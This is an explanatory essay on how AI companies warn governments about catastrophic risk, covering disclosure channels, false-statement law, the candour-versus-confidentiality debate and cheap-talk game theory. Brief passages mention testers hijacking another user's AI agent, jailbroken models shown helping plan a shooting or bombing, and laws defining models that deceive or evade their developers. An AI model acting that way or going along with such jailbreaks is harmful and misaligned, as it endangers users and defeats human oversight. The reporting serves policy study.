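# How AI companies warn governments about catastrophic risk, in private and in public

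## Background: the ways a company can warn a government

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models before release, and sometimes they find an ability that could do serious harm. The company then has to decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail. It can tell government officials in confidence, tell the public, or do both.

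Anthropic and OpenAI faced this decision in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote in a joint statement that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The government announced the weaknesses on 2 December. Three days later the companies confirmed their part, but did not say which algorithms were weak, how they had found out, or exactly when.

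The companies could have published everything at once, which would have let every bank and hospital start replacing the affected software but given attackers the same head start. They could also have told nobody, but that would have worked only until someone else found the same flaw. Their approach resembles coordinated disclosure, the security practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. This practice reflects a worry about information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The drawback is that outsiders have to take much of what the companies say on trust, including their assurance that the public faced no immediate threat.

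### Why officials depend on the companies

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing to car safety testing, in which the US road-safety agency crashes vehicles, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. A regulator can buy a car to test, but an unreleased AI model exists only on computers that its developer controls. The developer's own staff design and run the tests, and few officials have the equipment or training to repeat them. The US government's testing centre for advanced models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

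Government testers can be skilled despite small budgets. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes an exercise in which work with the US centre uncovered two flaws in OpenAI's agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws. Researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. For a separate exercise, OpenAI gave British testers non-public prototypes of its safeguards, along with test models that had no guardrails. Officials can therefore learn something about a model that its maker missed, but in these exercises they needed the maker's consent to start.

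That consent is still voluntary at the federal level. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a review in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly rules out using this review to create a mandatory licence. Three weeks after the president signed the order, Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others had submitted models, while the White House was still urging Meta to do so. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, says the review is likely to have gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

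### Catastrophic risk, and the difference between private and classified

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, the disabling of critical infrastructure or loss of human control over AI. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the transparency of frontier developers, defines it more narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The part about cyberattacks would not seem to cover a criminal who used a model to attack a power grid but supervised it closely throughout.

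The California law also defines "frontier developer" technically, as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The term's general meaning, a company building the most capable models, is more useful for following the argument about warnings.

Neither the executive order nor the California law requires a developer to tell the government on the day it finds a dangerous ability. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But such an incident generally means that harm has already happened or that a model has deceived its developer outside a test, so a worrying test result alone generally doesn't count. The result might reach the state in a summary of risks from internal use, which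 large developers send every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, and it might reach the public when the company releases the model. Until then, the company has wide discretion over whether to tell anyone.

In a private briefing, a company tells officials or legislators about a risk without publishing what it told them. A public warning is one that anyone can read or hear, such as testimony, an essay, a published report or an open letter. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies signed a letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

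A private warning can be classified or unclassified, though people often use "private" and "classified" interchangeably. A company can keep a trade secret or ask for discretion, but only the government can classify information, which legally restricts it to people with a government security clearance. After an unclassified private meeting, an official who has not signed a confidentiality agreement can usually call an academic and ask whether what the company said makes sense. If the meeting was classified, the official can discuss the restricted details only with others who hold a clearance and have a reason to know. Confidential reports under California's law fall between the two. They are exempt from public-records requests, and the state must limit access to staff who need them, but those staff do not need a federal clearance.

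A classified briefing is not necessarily more alarming than a private one. It may be classified because officials bring their own intelligence to it, and a company may raise a much graver matter in a private, unclassified conversation.

### The channels, from closed to open

The penalty for a false statement depends on where the speaker makes it. In the United States the main rule is section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Statements or entries generally*, which makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully tell a material falsehood in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The speaker does not have to be under oath. The maximum prison sentence is normally five years, and the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) puts the maximum fine for an organisation at $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offence, whichever is greater.

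The statute is narrower for statements made to Congress. Apart from administrative matters, it covers only those made in an "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* that the two companies had given separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, at a time when Anthropic was holding back its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement with these companies". It is far from clear whether a court would treat such a briefing as a review, so a false statement that could be a crime if made to an agency might not be one if made to a committee's staff.

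Sworn testimony is also subject to perjury law, which has the same maximum sentence of five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court does not count a literally true answer as perjury, even if it is deceptive. Staying silent is even safer legally, since prosecutors who charge someone with concealment under section 1001 must show that the person had a legal duty to disclose.

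California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. The ban isn't limited to any particular audience, so on its face it covers interviews as well as filings. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty, which applies to large developers, is capped at $1 million per violation.

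| Channel | Who hears it | Who can check it | Penalty for a false statement in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | Officials, legislators or staff with clearance | Cleared experts, if the developer gives them access to the model | Section 1001 before an agency; before Congress, only in an investigation or review |
| Unclassified private meeting | Whoever the host invites | Those present and anyone they are free to consult | As above, but often with no transcript to prove what someone said |
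| Confidential written report | The office that receives it | That office's staff, and later investigators, who have a fixed text | Section 1001 for a federal agency; up to $1 million under California's law |
| Closed session with legislators | Committee members and selected staff | Members, who can call other witnesses | Perjury if sworn; otherwise section 1001 for an investigation or review |
| Open testimony | Anyone | Rivals, former employees, academics, reporters | As for a closed session, plus California's penalty |
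| Published report | Anyone | Outside researchers, except for redactions and unreleased models | California's penalty |
| Press interview | The outlet's audience | Reporters and their other sources | California's penalty; section 1001 does not normally apply |

The table shows that as the legal risk of making a false statement falls, the number of people who could notice it rises. Federal criminal law bears most heavily on what a company tells an agency in private, where hardly anyone could notice a falsehood. In an interview or a published report, the legal risk is small, but thousands of people could notice, including former employees. A private warning is therefore not automatically more or less honest than a public one.

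How easily a warning can be checked also depends on its form, whatever the channel. Around the time of the classified briefings, members of the Homeland Security Committee attended a session on "jailbroken" models, which have been manipulated into ignoring their safety rules, and saw how such models could help with a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger told reporters afterward that what he had just seen was "very scary", according to Axios. A demonstration lets a legislator without technical training see a result directly, though the presenter still chooses which result to show. Published reports may have passages missing. California lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

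### Who listens, and what they can do

The White House can move fastest because an executive order needs no vote. It can direct agencies, bargain with companies and set the terms on which the rest of the government sees their models. It can also keep those terms secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it.

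Intelligence agencies can compare a company's account with what they know of foreign capabilities, and they can secure the government's most sensitive networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Under Executive Order 14409, its director also uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models", the ones that participating developers are asked to share early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, assess the models instead.

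Testing institutes such as CAISSI and UK AISI are the only audience that can test a claim about a model, but others may not learn the result. According to ABC News, CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, lacks a permanent leader, and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. A company that warns CAISSI in confidence is now likely to be warning the White House as well.

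Legislators can write binding rules, which none of the bodies above can do alone, and they can hold hearings that make a private concern public. They are slower than those bodies, and many depend on briefings for their technical knowledge. Other governments can protect their own networks and run their own tests if they are warned in time. In *The Many Open Questions*, a piece for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) says it is unclear whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

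The press cannot compel anyone to act, but reporters can compare a company's statements and look for people who disagree, and investors can sell their shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares to the public, as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models do not pose unacceptable risks. A warning meant for one of these audiences usually reaches the others. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled the markets in the first week of December 2026, before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements.

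### What the evidence has to settle

A company that addresses many audiences has the opportunity and some motive to vary its message. It might stress danger to a security agency and safety to shareholders, or frighten the public while lobbying quietly against regulation. Differences in detail between its private and public messages are weak evidence of inconsistency, because coordinated disclosure is meant to keep details such as attack methods from the public. Stronger evidence would be differences in how likely or severe the company says the harm is, or in what it asks the government to do. The private messages are usually hidden, so evidence of them has to come from leaks, lobbying records, former employees and documents that surface later.

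It is easier to see whether officials act after a warning than to establish why. An order issued a month after a briefing may result partly from the briefing, or from an intelligence report, a rival's complaint or an election. Evidence that officials changed a plan, or cited the company's findings as their reason, is a better sign of the briefing's influence than timing alone.

A warning's credibility depends on who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain or lose. Frontier developers know the most about their models but also have the most money at stake. A listener may suspect them of playing down a danger to protect sales, or of exaggerating it to advertise a product's power or to win rules that burden smaller rivals. Economists distinguish cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice from the speaker and which the listener cannot check, from costly signals, which require a sacrifice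 that an insincere speaker would not make. By that standard, a private warning about a model is weak evidence of sincerity if the company sells the model the next week, and considerably stronger evidence if the company keeps it off the market.

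## The arguments, and what theory says about when a warning is believed

People who debate private and public warnings mostly focus on consequences, such as who might misuse the information, whether officials would act on it, and how silence affects public debate. They say less about whether anyone would believe the warning, even though a warning has little effect if nobody believes it. Economists have studied that problem since the 1970s. One counterintuitive result is that the same company can be believable only in public or only in private, depending on what it stands to gain from each audience.

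### The case for confidentiality

The argument for telling officials first begins with information hazards: a public warning can help attackers, and more detail helps them more. Anyone can use a working attack that comes with instructions. A description of the type of flaw helps only skilled attackers, by narrowing their search. Even the news that a flaw exists, which is roughly what the companies disclosed about encryption, is useful to attackers who had stopped looking for one.

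Defenders also need time. Suppose that repairing a flaw across the banking system takes 90 days, and that a capable attacker needs 30 days to turn a published description into an attack. If the company publishes immediately, the banks are exposed for 60 days. If it tells the government and the software makers first and publishes 60 days later, the repairs finish just as the attack becomes possible. This only works if nobody leaks the flaw and no attacker finds it independently. Independent discovery becomes more likely as other developers' models catch up.

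This argument gives no reason to hide a company's opinion that its technology has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, or that the government should license large models, because neither opinion would help an attacker. Some dangers also have no patch to wait for before warning the public. If the worry is that future systems will escape human control, legislators and voters are among the people who would have to act, and a private briefing doesn't reach most of them.

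Another argument is that officials speak more freely when nobody will quote them. They can admit ignorance, ask an elementary question or float a policy without committing to it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of treaty negotiations, which might lose all real content if every statement were public, "leaving only vacuous posturing". An anecdote from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, fits this argument. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) describes a dinner where guests spoke cautiously to an elected official about AI helping Iran to make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger and included AI wiping out humanity, in a process that could start within three years.

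Both sides depend on continued access to each other. While federal review stays voluntary, an agency that embarrasses a company in public may get the next model late or not at all. A company that surprises the White House with an alarming press release may lose its contacts there. Discretion keeps the two sides talking, and its defenders would say that regular, frank meetings do more good than a dramatic announcement. But the same dependence gives officials a reason to stay quiet about something they ought to act on.

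Finally, a public warning can cause panic, where people rush to do things that leave them worse off, such as emptying their bank accounts over a flaw that engineers could have fixed in a month. Advance notice lets officials prepare instructions to release with the news. This argument is reasonable but the easiest to abuse, because the company judging whether the public would panic is often the one whose share price would fall.

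### The case for candour

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI start-up Conjecture, attacked tactical discretion in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They describe people who believe we should stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most mental work. These people think a stop is politically impossible, so they argue for something milder and keep quiet about their full view, which they fear would get them ignored. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, even though these people never state a falsehood, because it predictably leads listeners to believe false things. They include company leaders in the charge, writing that many will say in private that AGI progress would stop in a saner world, but won't say it publicly because it would hurt them in the race.

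Leahy and Alfour's argument is partly moral and partly about coordination, since each person who stays quiet makes it harder for the next to speak. They report hearing many times that theirs was a minority view among safety experts, and they blame experts who agreed with them in private. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's published promise to add safety measures, or to pause, when its models reach certain dangerous abilities. They say many safety advocates endorsed these policies loudly but kept quiet about preferring a stop, so politicians could conclude that there was an acceptable way to carry on.

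Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't misstate their preference elsewhere. Another said no social movement would have got far without compromise. A third asked whether most staff at the organisations believed the statement Leahy and Alfour wanted them to make, and worried that honest disagreement would start to look like secret dishonesty. This last objection seems to me the most serious for anyone judging companies, because an outsider can't easily tell whether someone is hiding a belief or doesn't hold it.

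Leahy and Alfour had called the researcher Paul Christiano the "loudest silence", and he answered within days. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause immediately, and that a durable, global and enforced pause would reduce risk more than even very good company policies. He still backed the policies because he thought a pause would be hard to achieve and costly, the current risk was low enough to make continuing defensible, and very good policies might cut the risk tenfold. Christiano was thus able to state both his ideal and his practical recommendation in a few paragraphs, and Holden Karnofsky, another supporter of the policies, did much the same in *We're Not Ready*. That piece opens by disclosing that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both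 Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

A commenter on Christiano's post compared the demand for such statements to making climate scientists endorse the end of capitalism. Others replied that the demand was narrower. One of them distinguished people who oppose a pause because they think it would go badly, which is a real disagreement, from people who would welcome a pause but won't say so because they think it is unlikely to happen. Advocates of candour object only to the second group's silence.

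Alfour's follow-up, *On lies and liars*, advises listeners to ignore what people say in private if they conceal it in public. He argues that explaining why something important can't be said openly is a convenient way for a speaker to persuade each listener in turn that they are the one hearing the truth. He also warns that arguing with such people in private lets them practice, because they first hear an objection where there are no public consequences and have an answer ready by the next debate. His advice goes too far where secrecy has an independent justification, as with an unpatched flaw, but his argument fairly describes the problem an official faces after a frank conversation with a chief executive.

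Soares makes the more practical argument that bluntness works. When he and Eliezer Yudkowsky sought endorsements for a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, they approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This evidence is encouraging but thin. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had endorsed it publicly when Soares wrote.

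His other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Legislators weakened it before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had urged its drafters to write openly about extinction. He thinks politicians saw such proposals as attempted regulatory capture, and cites JD Vance's complaint that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have". He asks why people who really expected everyone to die would propose annual paperwork. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite conclusion, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares concedes that the veto fits both views.

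In the LessWrong discussion of Soares's essay, a critic argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate. Another commenter thought the chance of disaster was closer to 25% than 90%, and could not honestly say "this should stop" without knowing how it would stop, because a badly managed halt might make things worse.

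A company can be candid in Soares's sense and keep operating. One of his examples of a courageous statement is for a developer who thinks that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but is building it anyway because they believe they will do it better than the next person. His examples of cowardice include a speaker who believes the danger is substantial but talks of "unlikely but extreme cases". Neither Soares nor Leahy and Alfour ask anyone to publish instructions for an attack. A company could therefore keep technical details confidential and still state publicly how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and what it wants the government to do. Candour and confidentiality conflict instead over access, frank conversation and panic.

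### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that it matters much whether a company warns in private or in public, because it has something to sell either way. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives found a new method, drawing attention to speculative future dangers and away from present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models and then did not observe it. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an industry warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that the companies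 had designed. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

The sequence suggests a motive but doesn't establish one. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that companies noticed the story worked than that they had a secret plan. His explanation also can't cover everyone who warns of extinction. MIRI sells no AI and wants the race to end, although Soares's essay asks readers to pre-order his book.

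The other suspicion is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the regulated firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies the idea to large technology companies and quotes the economist George Stigler's 1971 conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry". A rule's benefits to an established firm are large and concentrated, while its costs are spread across millions of people who have little reason to organise. Regulators who lack expertise turn to the firms for guidance. Compliance also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. A safety rule that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but 20% for one earning $50 million. Legislators can limit this effect by exempting small firms from the heavier duties, as California did in SB 53.

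Capture can happen even when everyone is sincere. A company may honestly fear its technology and still propose rules that happen to suit it, and in a private meeting no smaller rival is present to object. A private warning can also be marketing to a very large customer, since a security agency may want to buy a model that frightens it.

Some critics accuse AI companies of trying to deflect regulation, and others accuse them of seeking regulation they can capture. A company trying to deflect regulation can be expected to ask for voluntary rules and more time, while one seeking regulatory capture would ask for licences and demanding standards. A company with either motive could still be telling the truth about the danger. A motive to mislead is a reason to discount its warning, and the theory of cheap talk offers a way to work out by how much.

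### How much an interested party can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard theory. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and can convey it only by cheap talk, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Here the sender is a company that knows how risky its AI model is, and the receiver is the officials who must decide how strongly to respond.

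Suppose the risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Officials want a response equal to the risk. The company always wants the response to be 0.1 higher, perhaps because it is more cautious than the officials or because strict rules would hurt its rivals. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. Officials know about the company's bias.

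Exact reports can't be credible in this setting. If officials believed them, a company that saw a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the response it wanted. Officials would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then add more. Vague reports can remain credible, because a company that can only say "low" or "high" can't exaggerate by a small amount.

To find the boundary between the two messages, call it *c*. Officials who hear "low" know only that the risk is between 0 and *c*, so they respond at the midpoint, *c*/2. When they hear "high" they respond at (*c* + 1)/2. A company whose risk is exactly *c* must find both responses equally good, which means that the response it wants, *c* + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

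*c* + 0.1 = (2*c* + 1)/4, so *c* = 0.3.

"Low" therefore means a risk below 0.3 and gets a response of 0.15, while "high" means a risk above 0.3 and gets 0.65. A company that sees a risk of 0.2 and wants a response of 0.3 would like to exaggerate a little. But "high" would get a response 0.35 above its target, while "low" gets one only 0.15 below, so the company truthfully says "low".

A third message would not fit. In the MIT lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) derives the rule that each interval must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Even if the lowest of three intervals had almost no width, the other two would need about 0.4 and 0.8, which together exceed the whole range. When the bias reaches 0.25, the required difference is 1, so two intervals do not fit either and the company conveys nothing, however well informed it is.

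Two crude messages, "low" and "high", are still useful because they reduce the officials' average squared error from about 0.083 with no information to about 0.031. The company gains by the same amount, so both sides would prefer a smaller bias and a wider range of messages. But there is always another stable outcome, which economists call babbling, in which officials ignore every message and the company has no reason to choose its words carefully. Officials who have decided that all AI warnings are hype may already be in this situation.

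The meaning of "high" and "low" depends on the direction of the company's bias. If the company wanted a response 0.1 lower than officials do, to protect its sales, the boundary would move to 0.7. "High" would then mean a risk above 0.7, for which the right response is 0.85, and "low" would mean any risk below that, for which the right response is 0.35. The same warning therefore calls for a stronger response if it comes from a company that usually plays risks down.

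A company's warnings can still be precise when the facts come in distinct steps. Suppose the risk can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the company again wants a response 0.1 higher than officials do. An honest report gets a response 0.1 below what the company wants, while exaggerating by one step would get one 0.15 above it, so the company reports the exact level. Officials may therefore learn more by asking whether a model completed a particular attack unaided than by asking how dangerous it is.

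### Two audiences at once

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the company talks only to officials. Customers, investors and voters also hear what real companies say, and Farrell and Gibbons worked out how a second audience changes what the first can believe. In their game the sender is one of two types, here a company with a dangerous model or a company with a safe one. Each audience treats the company according to which type it believes the company is. Whether the company can be believed depends on how much each type gains when an audience identifies it correctly rather than mistaking it for the other type.

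A truthful message is credible in private if neither type loses when that audience identifies it correctly. In public, the company has to give both audiences the same message, so each type's gains and losses from the two audiences are added together. A public message is credible if the total is zero or more for each type. The numbers below are invented to show two situations.

| Company | Type of model | Gain from officials | Gain from the public | Total | Where a truthful message is credible |
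|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boastful company | Dangerous | +3 | −2 | +1 | Only in public |
| | Safe | −1 | +2 | +1 | |
| Exposed company | Dangerous | +2 | −4 | −2 | Only in private, to officials |
| | Safe | +1 | +1 | +2 | |

The boastful company wants officials to think its model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous and officials believe it, the company gets government help with security, and perhaps contracts, for a payoff of +3. If the model is safe and officials learn this, the company loses their attention, for a payoff of −1. The company wants the public to think the model is safe. Customers and investors leave if they learn it is dangerous, for a payoff of −2, and bring business if they learn it is safe, for a payoff of +2.

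In private, this company would tell officials that its model is dangerous and customers that it is safe, whatever the truth, so neither audience should believe it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. If its model were safe, falsely claiming danger would gain it 1 from officials but lose it 2 from customers. If its model were dangerous, falsely claiming safety would gain it 2 from customers but lose it 3 from officials. In either case, the company does better by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and it is the best theoretical support for the candour camp's demand that companies speak to everyone at once.

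The exposed company has no reason to mislead officials in private. If its model is dangerous, they can help it fix the problem (+2), and if the model is safe, they will let it release without delay (+1). Public news of a dangerous model would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and attract attackers (−4), while news of a safe one would modestly increase sales (+1). A company with a dangerous model would therefore claim in public that it was safe, because telling the truth would leave it 2 worse off overall. Officials can believe the company's warnings when it gives them privately, but its public reassurances are worthless. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because adding a second audience prevents honest communication with the first. They give the example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

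A company that warns officials in private and says something bland in public could therefore be either of these. The two cases differ in whether a company with a safe model would profit from frightening officials. An official who knows how the company earns its money and what it hopes to get from the government can make a fair guess about which case applies.

A company may stay silent even when a public message would be credible. Suppose that when the boastful company says nothing, officials treat its model as dangerous and the public treats it as safe. If the model is dangerous, silence earns the company 3 from officials and 0 from the public, for a total of 3 instead of the 1 it would get by speaking publicly. If the model is safe, silence earns 0 from officials and 2 from the public, which is also better than 1. The company therefore prefers silence in both cases. Farrell and Gibbons predict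 that a sender in this position may refuse to speak in public but willingly make meaningless statements in private. A legal duty to publish would bring out information that such a company would never volunteer.

Some of these results hold only when there are two types. In Farrell and Gibbons's game, a company that would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third type and found cases in which private messages informed the audiences but no public message was credible. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) shows that with a continuous range of risks, as in Crawford and Sobel's theory, a sender that can inform both audiences privately can always convey at least something publicly. In laboratory experiments, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear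 evidence that adding a second audience changed how senders and receivers communicated.

### Costly signals and advice against interest

A company that can't make its words credible may be able to act instead. Michael Spence's 1973 theory of the job market explains how this works for education. Koessler's (2008) lecture slides, also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, give a numerical version. Employers pay 3 to workers they believe are able and 1 to the others. A course makes nobody more productive, but it takes effort equivalent to 1 for an able worker and 3 for a less able one. An able worker who takes the course ends up with 2, while a less able worker would end up with 0. Either would get 1 without it, so only the able worker takes it, and employers can infer ability from who took the course.

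Withholding a model from sale can work the same way. Suppose it costs a company 1 if its model is dangerous, since accidents and lawsuits would have used up most of the revenue, and 3 if its model is safe. If being believed is worth 2, only the company with the dangerous model will hold back. The signal depends on this difference, so a sacrifice that hurt both companies equally would prove nothing, however large it was. A company without enough computing power to sell its model widely also gives up little by withholding it, so its restraint is weak evidence of danger. Individuals can send costly signals too, as when the researcher Jacob Coxon forfeited equity on leaving Anthropic in 2026.

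Listeners can also learn from a speaker's known leanings. Randall Calvert, in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), showed that a rational decision maker may have good reason to seek a biased adviser, even if the advice is no easier to get and the bias has no value in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the argument to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

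An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the company that made it leans towards reassurance, warning them about 40% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. After a warning, their estimate should rise to 83%. After a reassurance, it should fall only to 13%, because the company would probably have said all was well anyway. If the company instead leans towards alarm, warning about 98% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, a warning should raise the estimate only to 29%, but a reassurance should lower it to about 1%.

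Much of the disagreement between companies and sceptics is about which way frontier developers lean. People who see them as ordinary businesses eager to sell should take their warnings very seriously. People who think that fear is good for business should mostly discount the warnings, but should give great weight to a developer's statement that a risk is small. Officials have to decide which way a company leans before they can apply Calvert's rule, and it may lean one way before a share sale and the other way when a rival is about to release a model.

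### What the theories leave out

Keeping briefings secret can protect honest warnings by some companies and dishonest warnings by others. When a private briefing might leak, the company weighs the public's reaction by the chance of a leak. The exposed company with a dangerous model gains 2 from honesty with officials but loses 4 if the briefing leaks, so it stays honest only while the chance of a leak is below one half. The boastful company with a safe model is tempted to frighten officials until that chance reaches one half, after which the threat of losing customers keeps it honest.

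Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation. A company that expects to brief the same officials every few months has more to lose from a false alarm than one that speaks once, provided the officials can find out that the alarm was false. They often can't when the risk is catastrophic. If a company warns of an attack, and the government acts and no attack happens, the warning may have been mistaken, or the government's action may have prevented the attack.

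The theories also assume that the sender knows the truth. A company's researchers may disagree about how dangerous a model is, and the executive who briefs the government may pass on one side's view in good faith. Officials may also differ among themselves, since a commerce department and a spy agency may want different responses to the same risk. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer from a sender's choice to say in private what they could have said in public.

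A second informed company can help officials learn the truth. Wolitzky shows that two senders who report separately may both tell the truth if the receiver can respond to any disagreement with an action they both dislike. For instance, officials could question rival developers separately about a similar risk and threaten to delay both companies' releases if their answers conflict. The threat has to be believable, and rivals with the same bias may give the same misleading answer.

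Testing changes the situation more than anything else on this list. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which senders can withhold information but can't lie about it. When a government institute can run the company's model, part of the conversation moves from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure. The institute may still know less than the company, which creates the trade-off Park and Squintani (2024) describe in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, between an adviser who shares the leader's aims and a more biased one with better information. A refusal to be tested can also be informative, because a company whose model is safe has every reason to invite the testers in. Officials can therefore hold a refusal against the company, unless it has another good reason to refuse, such as a trade secret that the test would expose.

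## The public record: testimony, essays and open letters

Leaders of AI companies have been warning governments in public for about a decade. Their statements are dated, so anyone can compare what a speaker asked for in different years, which is rarely possible with private briefings.

### Early alarms, 2017 to 2019

In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and co-chaired OpenAI, then a small non-profit, and he said his concern came from seeing the most advanced systems. He argued that governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong, and that with AI this would be too late. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that he wanted rules before anyone knew what they would be dealing with. Musk replied that a new agency should learn about the technology before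 writing rules, but no such agency followed. He didn't name a system that might do the harm, so the governors could not check his warning.

OpenAI gave its first well-known warning about a particular model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs of English. It declined to publish the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. Two graduate students also published their own copy of the full model in August, so withholding the original after that protected very little. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

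Headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a company holds back a model. OpenAI had claimed much less than the headlines did. It never predicted a catastrophe, and it admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It withheld the model while uncertain, watched for misuse and then released it, which is roughly what a careful company would do. But to most people it looked like a false alarm. OpenAI also had no product to sell in early 2019, so it lost little by holding back, and the decision was weak evidence of sincerity.

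The episode probably made later warnings less believable to researchers and journalists, judging by how often they mention it. Legislators don't seem to have held it against OpenAI, since senators from both parties welcomed its chief executive's warnings four years later.

### Testimony in 2023

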